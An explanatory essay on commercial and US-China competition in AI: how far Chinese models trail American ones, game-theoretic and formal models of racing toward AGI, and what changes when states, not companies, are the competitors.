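# Corporate and state competition in AI, and what Chinese state ownership changes

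## What counts as an AI race, and who is in it?

An AI race is competition in which each party gains by reaching a capability before its rivals and may accept more risk to do so. Companies race for customers, investors and researchers. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, race for military strength and economic weight. Racing can make AI less safe because a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to spend another three months testing a model before selling it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey of the dangers of AI, treats this pressure as an amplifier because it makes every other danger more likely, from deliberate misuse to loss of control.

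The word "race" covers at least three kinds of competition with different stakes. In commercial competition, one company wins a contract that another wanted, and the loser loses money. In a military arms race, each state builds weapons because the other state's weapons threaten it, and the loser risks military defeat. States also compete for general technological power. Each wants its own industries, chips and technical standards to prevail, and the rewards arrive over decades.

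American officials often treat the last two as one. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan likens the contest to the space race and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". An article in Lawfare objects that the space race had a finish line, planting a flag on the Moon, and that AI has none. Whether a finish line exists matters for safety. Some people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, to give its first owner a lasting advantage. If they are right, second place is worth very little, and a party might reasonably accept considerable danger to come first. If there is no such finish line, a party can survive coming second and gains less by rushing.

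### Why two cautious parties may both hurry

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between careful testing and hurrying. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B would both rather be careful together (3 points each) than hurry together (2 each). But if B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by taking care, and if B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by taking care. A therefore gets one point more by hurrying in either case. The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The extra point represents the racing incentive, which is what a company or state gains by moving faster than it would if one rule bound all its rivals. Neither party has to be reckless or misinformed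 for this to happen, which is why, as Grey and Segerie note, collective action can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem.

Several changes to the numbers would undo this result. For example, if accidents or lawsuits took more than one extra point from a party that hurried, caution would be its better choice whatever the rival did. That condition is hard to meet when much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

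If we leave the damage aside and change only the value of beating a careful rival, from 4 to 2.5, A does best by being careful when B is careful and hurrying when B hurries. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. Being careful gives A 3 if B is careful and 1 if B hurries, while hurrying gives A 2.5 and 2 in the same two cases. A should be careful only if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above two-thirds. Two governments that cannot see into each other's laboratories may well not be that confident. Their position resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind.

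Repetition can also encourage caution. Suppose the parties play the game in the original table repeatedly, and each responds to a rival's haste by hurrying in every later round. A party that hurries first gains one point in that round but loses one point in every later round, so caution is worthwhile if each party values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if the parties can observe each other and there is a next round, and a true finish line would mean there isn't one.

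The last remedy is to bind every competitor at once with a limit on pace or a safety duty, and to make the penalty for breaking it larger than the incentive to race. A government can impose such a rule on the companies in its territory, but no authority can impose one on the United States and China. They would need an agreement that let each check the other's compliance.

### The companies and the governments

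A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The United States has few such developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI also build models.

China's field is much more crowded. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have their own model families, as do smaller firms such as MiniMax and StepFun. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks these firms compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. In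 The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea describes a price war in a market of more than 1,100 language models and says the industry could remain unprofitable until 2030. The "US-China race" is therefore also a commercial race between companies within each country.

Many Chinese developers release open weights, the trained parameters of a model, so that anyone can run or modify it. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their models instead. They also have far more to spend. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed figure, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). China's figure probably understates its spending, according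 to the Index, because some of the money comes through state-backed funds. Whether such money gives the state control of a company depends on who holds the shares and what rights come with them.

The two governments compete mainly by shaping what these companies can do. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also cited the need to win the race when he defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. China's "AI+" initiative promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, but how much the Chinese leadership wants AGI is disputed.

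### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with its Capabilities Index, which uses results from many benchmarks (standard tests) to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty, and so puts the models on one scale. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, in data that run to December 2025.

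The 2026 estimates cover individual models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US government, uses similar statistics and adds private tests. CAISI (2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), compared Epoch's method with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. The most recent figure is from an Epoch comparison of GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Tom's Hardware reported in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

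| Chinese model | Estimate from | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General capability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General capability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tasks | About 4 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 |
| GLM 5.3 | Epoch, via Tom's Hardware | General capability | 6 to 7 |

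The Artificial Analysis figure is the outlier. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of that index, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed an OpenAI model seven months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. By late November, after Artificial Analysis had changed its method and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 65 on the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47.

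Claims that the gap has closed usually rest on percentages. The Stanford index put the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March 2026. In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of about 3 percent on LiveBench (83.4 against 81.1). Small percentages are weak evidence of parity, because strong models bunch together near the top of easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a high-school mathematics set and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview scored 80.1.

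The gap between American and Chinese models also shows no clear trend. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's finding that the gap was widening, along with Artificial Analysis data that showed it roughly constant. Two months later, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a British government estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware now says the gap may reach nine months, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

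All these figures date models by public release, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates the gap at six to seven months and would add about two more to account for this. It also argues that much of China's pace depends on America's. The leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk attributes the smaller actual lead to fast-following, which means advancing more cheaply by learning from a leader's published work, models, methods or leaked secrets. One form is distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The 13-month figure is an extrapolation and the evidence on distillation is thin, so the estimated effect of fast-following is rough. Even half that effect, though,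 would mean that Chinese developers' speed depends partly on American progress.

### Five races between two states

A state might want more than a lead in models. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five US-China races. The first is the race to innovate, a sprint toward AGI in which they think the United States has a narrow and fragile lead. The second is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, where they think slow procurement hinders the United States and a policy of fusing civilian and military technology helps China. The third is to spread AI through the economy while managing job losses, where China's strength is manufacturing. The fourth is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which both sides cut corners on safety.

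The fifth item is an outcome that the other races may lead to, the bottom right cell of the payoff table, and no government sets out to win it. Distinguishing the first four matters here because a state can compete hard in one and less hard in another. A government that subsidises factory robots and hospital software is racing in adoption, and it can use models that are six months old. Its haste may eliminate jobs or cause accidents at work, but it gives no developer a direct reason to train a more dangerous model.

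*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China's policy is aimed more at putting AI to use than at sprinting to AGI. In 2024 China had about 2.03 million factory robots at work, against 394,000 in the United States. It is much less certain that China leads in using AI more broadly. A 2024 survey found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States.

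### Three claims about where the danger comes from

One claim is that companies drive the risk. On this view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would hurry even if China had no AI industry, because each can lose customers to the other two. Release dates give this claim some initial support. According to scaling01, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, so the nearest threat to an American developer is usually another American developer. But close release dates do not prove that companies hurry because of their domestic rivals. Better evidence would be companies shortening tests or dropping safety commitments when a domestic rival launches a product, but not responding similarly to Chinese releases.

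A second claim is that states drive the AI race. Evidence for this would be governments paying for more speed than customers would, pressing developers to deliver, or waiving safety rules for strategic reasons. Development should also stay fast where the market offers little reward for speed. Chinese cases are harder to interpret because a company with a state shareholder may hurry for profit, on government instruction, or both.

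The third claim is that each rivalry feeds the other. Companies can cite the foreign rival to oppose domestic rules that would bind them all, and without those rules they keep racing one another. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents this lobbying. The technology executive Alexandr Wang told President Trump in a public message that America must win "the AI War", and the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks argued that the United States should not slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. In the other direction, American companies' releases would help Chinese developers progress through fast-following. Establishing the claim would require seeing a change in one rivalry followed by a change in the other, such as a safety bill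 that fails because legislators fear China, or Chinese progress that slows when American developers release less.

Statements alone are not enough to distinguish between these claims, because an executive who warns about China may be sincere, lobbying, or both. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence. A chip company that warned of Chinese dominance while pressing for permission to sell to Chinese developers would be putting its revenue first. If a developer turned away profitable Chinese customers on security grounds, its decision would be harder to explain by commercial rivalry.

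## Why would competition between companies make AI riskier?

The claim that companies drive the risk depends on a trade-off between safety and speed. A company cannot use the same computing power and researchers for both at once, and speed is worth more when a rival might arrive first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this could become a race to the bottom. To protect their places in the race, companies could keep cutting their spending on safety, security and impact evaluation until winning is barely worthwhile, even counting the data, talent and locked-in customers that come with being first.

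How much risk competing companies would take depends on factors such as the number of competitors and how much of the damage a careless company would suffer itself. Verbal arguments leave these quantities unspecified. Several formal models include them in equations, and their results differ on some important points.

### A race in which cutting corners helps a team win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

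The maximum μ shows how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which rarely changes who wins if μ is 10 but nearly always does if μ is 0.1.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Between companies, e would be high if the winner took the whole market and low if the runner-up could still make good profits.

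Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all of them choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking first place from a rival is worth s × e, because the rival would have succeeded with probability s and that success would have cost the team e. The gain is εse/μ.
- In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

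Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit of getting further ahead equals the expected harm from being less careful, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ is larger than en, they choose complete safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time. Each of the five is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while the benefit of getting ahead stays the same.

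Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster, in percent, when μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Its own capability | 33 | 67 | 19 | 44 |
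| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 | 23 | 45 |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row, as expected. More surprisingly, public information about capability can make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take full precautions only if its lead over the second team is at least e. If the lead is smaller, it has to cut precautions to stay ahead, so a close race is dangerous when the teams know it is close.

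There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. This happens because only weak teams take safety risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

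The teams in this model choose their level of safety once and never see a rival speed up or slow down. The model also leaves out time, although much of the debate over AI companies is about whether they should wait.

### How much danger must a month of delay remove?

In the single-author preprint *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out when a frontier developer, or lab, would accept a delay.

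The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power (compute) to put into capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Danger comes from using a capable AI model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both kinds of danger. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

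A lab that waits therefore reaches each new level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the models it already has. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces total hazard. A total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay reduces that total by 0.01.

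Now suppose N labs are level and one of them considers arriving a month sooner.

Each of the N labs accounts for 1/N of the industry's danger, so a lab that hurries by a month adds V/N to the total hazard. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, so all N labs lose that fraction of their expected earnings. The lab that hurried counts only its own loss. The losses it ignores are the hazard externality, the share of the danger from one party's speed that falls on others.

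A lab gains in two ways from arriving a month sooner. It gets its money earlier, which makes that money worth more by the monthly discount rate r, and it has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, which Gan writes as Π. Every surviving lab keeps a business worth B whether or not it wins, so with N labs the prize is a share π = Π/(Π + NB) of the industry's total value. The symbol κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. When the labs are level, a one-month head start raises a lab's expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N. This second gain is the contest for the prize, the part of the racing incentive that comes from taking the winner's reward from a rival.

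**The condition.** The lab is willing to wait only if the cost of hurrying is at least as large as the gain:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule makes all the labs wait together, no lab's chance of winning changes, and one of them still gets the prize. The full hazard V counts because every lab slows down, so the labs should accept another month of waiting whenever V ≥ r.

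In the three-lab case r is 0.25 percent a month, π is 0.5 and κ is 0.075. With that κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, against one-third if all three are level. The hurdle that V must clear has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
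| Total when racing | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | About 8.3 |

The hurdle a delay must clear is 33 times as high when the labs race as it is under a common rule. If a delay has a V of 5 percent, each of the three labs would refuse it on its own, but all three would profit from a rule that made them wait together.

### What happens to the three labs

The difference in hurdles produces very different futures in Gan's calculations:

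| Scenario | Compute for capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three labs racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four labs racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, but capability still advances because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A government might not hold companies back for as long as four years. If a rule could delay them by only one year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent, as the last row shows.

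Extra labs raise the hurdle from 5.0 percent a month with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, mainly because each new lab is one more rival to take the prize from. This result assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle is largest with three labs and then shrinks, so labs may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises with each extra lab in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

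If only one of three labs cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve, because the rivals are still moving quickly and their models account for two-thirds of the danger. A joint promise would not last without enforcement either, because once every lab had slowed to the agreed pace, V would be 0.25 percent a month, far below the 8.3 percent that makes waiting worthwhile for a single lab. The voluntary White House Accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged.

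### How much of this comes from the assumptions?

Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. Nobody measured the 75 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than general estimates because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed. That seems fair, but it doesn't show how much higher the figure should be.

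The results depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. When Gan reran the model with that chance set at 25 percent, the racing hurdle fell from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. A common rule still lowered the risk, from 25 to about 4 percent, but the reduction was 21 points rather than 69. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would make labs go faster than Gan assumed, so the contest for the prize isn't needed to explain their speed.

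The racing speed is an assumption too. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set κ to the value that makes this their best choice. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore what remains after subtracting the other two parts from 8.3, and citing it as evidence that companies care mostly about beating one another would be circular. The calculation supports a weaker claim, that if labs really would race that hard when a month's delay removed that much danger, impatience and the hazard externality could not explain it, and something like a contest would have to.

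The contest's share of the risk is just as slippery. Racing gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and a common rule gives 6, so there is a gap of 69 points to divide between the contest and the hazard externality. Gan tried removing them in both orders:

- If the prize becomes a lottery that ignores arrival dates, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent. The contest then accounts for 91 percent of the gap.
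- If each lab is first made to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards takes it from 33 to 6, which is only 39 percent of the gap.

The answers differ because the effects of the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over the two orders of subtraction, the contest's share of the risk is 65 percent. In the run with a 25 percent full-speed risk, its share is 69 or 20 percent depending on the order, and the average is 44 percent, so on average the hazard externality accounts for more of the risk. The contest causes nine-tenths of the risk only in one scenario and with one order of subtraction.

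The four-lab row shows another weakness. The labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, which leaves none for customers. No real company could afford that. It happens because Gan left customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that including it could change how fast they race. It is hard to guess whether they would race faster or slower, because serving customers would take compute away from research, but customers also pay for better models.

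Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports having checked all the output. The racing condition is short enough for a reader to verify by hand, but the simulated percentages can't be checked that way.

### Do more companies always mean more danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which a fixed pool of resources is split among firms. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams have no budget, and in Gan's, each lab keeps its own compute however many rivals join. In the 2026 model, each firm divides its part of the pool between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. As the pool is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed, and the chance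 that AGI ends in disaster goes up.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from somebody reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race for it. In an account of the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could describe the executives who publicly warn that AI may be catastrophic and keep building it. They might be sincere about the danger and still see no benefit in dropping out alone.

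The effect of extra money also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make the outcome safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability.

So in three models with different set-ups, more competitors mostly mean more risk. I would not count these results as three independent pieces of evidence, because each model is built on the assumption that there is a trade-off between speed and safety.

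The models disagree more about what happens when one company holds back. According to UChicago Harris, competitors should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down themselves, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on Π/B, the value of the prize relative to the business that every survivor keeps. When one of N labs slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is 3, the value Gan chose for Π/B, so a small act of restraint doesn't change the rivals' pace. If the prize were relatively less valuable, a modest pledge by one company could make the others go faster.

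### When the danger is large enough to stop the race

Competitors who face the same danger all have an interest in avoiding it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when that interest is strong enough for two profit-seeking firms to hold back without a government's help. Unlike the teams and labs above, the firms it describes watch each other and can change speed at any moment.

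In this model, safety knowledge improves at a steady speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing together at speed g, and "racing" means advancing at speed 1.

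What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), they only race.** The extra growth that both firms get from racing is worth more to them than the danger costs. They have no wish to cooperate.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace.** Both would rather pace together, but a firm that slowed down while its rival kept going would lose too much.
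- **Above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable.** Even against a rival that always races, the leading firm can gain by slowing to speed g for a short time before it races again.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, the firms could pace or not, depending on what each expects of the other. This is like the two-player game, where A should be careful only if it trusts B enough. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

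This seriously challenges the idea that commercial rivals must race whatever the danger. It also exposes a gap in Gan's results. Gan's labs set one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot hold back on condition that the others do. Gan also refitted κ for each new level of danger to keep the labs putting half their compute into research, which means those runs cannot show whether greater danger would have made them slow down.

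Pacing can fail for two reasons. First, if the leading firm is already far beyond what safety research can handle, it may prefer to keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much. Second, pacing depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms could hide new capabilities until release, a firm that cheated could build a lead before its rival noticed. At intermediate levels of danger, cooperation broke down if capabilities stayed hidden for too long. American developers already keep their best AI models in-house for months.

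In this model, more information makes the race safer, while in Armstrong's model it usually makes the race more dangerous. Both results can be right because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by cutting their own precautions. A firm that can react later can also punish a rival for speeding up, which made caution worthwhile when the two-player game was repeated.

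Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), gives a more mixed picture. In its model, each firm decides when to stop developing for good, and may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low, both continue until disaster is certain. If trust is moderate, they might stop immediately or never. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be "very hard" to get. Taken at face value, their position is the moderate-trust case, in which each firm would stop if it could rely on the others to stop.

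### Would the market reward a safer company?

One objection to all these models is that they treat safety purely as an expense, when companies have commercial reasons to provide it. A bank or hospital will not buy a model that leaks records or ignores instructions. A company that has an accident loses customers to its competitors. Courts can make a developer pay for harm to outsiders, so that it bears part of the hazard externality itself. Some safety work also improves the product, since a model that reliably does what its user intended is both safer and easier to sell. If these rewards are large enough, competition could push companies towards safety. Fudenberg and Koh partly agree, noting that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms had to bear some of society's losses as well as their own.

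The objection is right about much everyday safety work, but the argument for a race to the bottom can still hold. Askell and colleagues point out that it holds even if responsible development adds some speed, as long as the same resources would add more if the company spent them on something else. Training a model to follow instructions may well be the best commercial use of those resources. Holding back a finished model for three months to look for a rare and catastrophic fault probably isn't, because the fault is unlikely to appear before a customer signs the contract.

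The models already include the damage a catastrophe would do to business. A disaster leaves Armstrong's teams with nothing, destroys all of Gan's labs and ends the profits of both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms, yet in many of the cases they race anyway. The market can make a difference only if it rewards caution before any catastrophe happens. In Gan's three-lab case, a month's head start raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent (0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from the better chance of winning). At the racing pace, the lab's own share of the added danger just offsets that gain. If all three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, that share would fall below 0.1 percent a month. To keep a lab at that pace, a reputation for safety would have to be worth about 2.7 percent of its expected payoff for every month of delay. Such a reputation could be worth more to a company that sells mainly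 to banks than to one that offers a free chatbot.

Even if the market persuaded labs to do more safety work, racing could offset some of the benefit. Gan calculated that if all three labs raised safety from 5 to 25 percent of their compute, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also feel safer and race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. In another run, Gan made safety research 25 percent more productive. This would have cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the labs had kept the same speed, but they sped up and it fell only to 66. On these figures, safer methods are well worth having even in a race, although racing removes about a quarter of their benefit.

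Liability is the most promising of the market's corrections, because it can cover harm to people who never bought the product. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a developer that risks killing thousands of people faces the same maximum penalty, bankruptcy, as one that risks killing millions. Courts would therefore have to hold developers liable for smaller failures, while the company can still pay and the evidence still exists. Where liability does work, it works less because of competition than because the law binds every competitor that a court can reach.

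## What changes when the competitors are states?

No court has authority over both the United States and China, so a rule that would bind rival companies cannot bind the two governments in the same way. States also differ from companies in what they stand to win and what they can do to each other, and some of these differences make the race between states less dangerous.

| | Companies | States |
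|---|---|---|
| What the winner gains | Customers, profits and talent | Military and economic power, perhaps lasting dominance |
| Who can enforce a rule | The government of each country they work in | Nobody, so both sides must want to keep it |
| Number of rivals | Three leading American developers and many Chinese ones | Mainly two |
| Visibility of progress | Clear once a product is on sale | Poor when the work is military or secret |
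| Courts and customers | Lawsuits and lost sales punish carelessness | Little exposure to either |
| Sabotage or war | Theft of secrets at most | Cyberattacks, bombing and war |

In the formal models, the danger of a race depends heavily on how much is at stake. In Armstrong's model, the race was usually more dangerous when enmity was high, meaning that a team lost a lot if a rival succeeded. A company that comes second can usually keep selling something, whereas a government may expect a rival's success to leave it defenceless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In this model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state then knows whether racing to build it could succeed.

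Competition law may prevent rival companies from making an agreement. Gan notes that a common rule on research raises questions under that law, and that even the regular meetings on standards planned under the White House Accord may do so. Two governments can agree on whatever they like, but nobody can enforce their agreement, so both sides must gain from keeping it. *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the international nuclear inspectorate, describes one such bargain, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

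Two governments can negotiate an agreement more easily than a dozen companies can, because fewer parties have to agree. Each government also knows whom to blame if the agreement fails.

Secrecy and weak accountability count against states. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which worked in closed cities that most maps left out. One of its laboratories caused a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. A company with that record would have lost its customers and been sued by its victims.

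The two columns of the table overlap because both governments rely on companies to build frontier models. Those companies still have to please customers, and outsiders can learn much about their capabilities from their products. The overlap would shrink if either government moved its best AI work into a secret programme.

### Being overtaken, going to war and losing control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the United States should avoid provoking a race to superintelligence. They warn that in such a race, a rival might overtake the United States, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI.

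The argument about being overtaken starts from the premise that at most one country can win, and that it might not be the United States. That alone does not show that racing is a mistake, since a country that stays out can also fall behind. The argument also assumes that China is not yet sprinting to superintelligence but would start if it believed America was. Rendall and colleagues point to China's public conduct and to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If they are right, an American sprint could create the competitor it was meant to beat. But this danger gives the United States no reason to hold back if China would sprint anyway.

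Competition between states could lead to war in several ways. Military AI could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that was losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both overestimate their strength and expect to win. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

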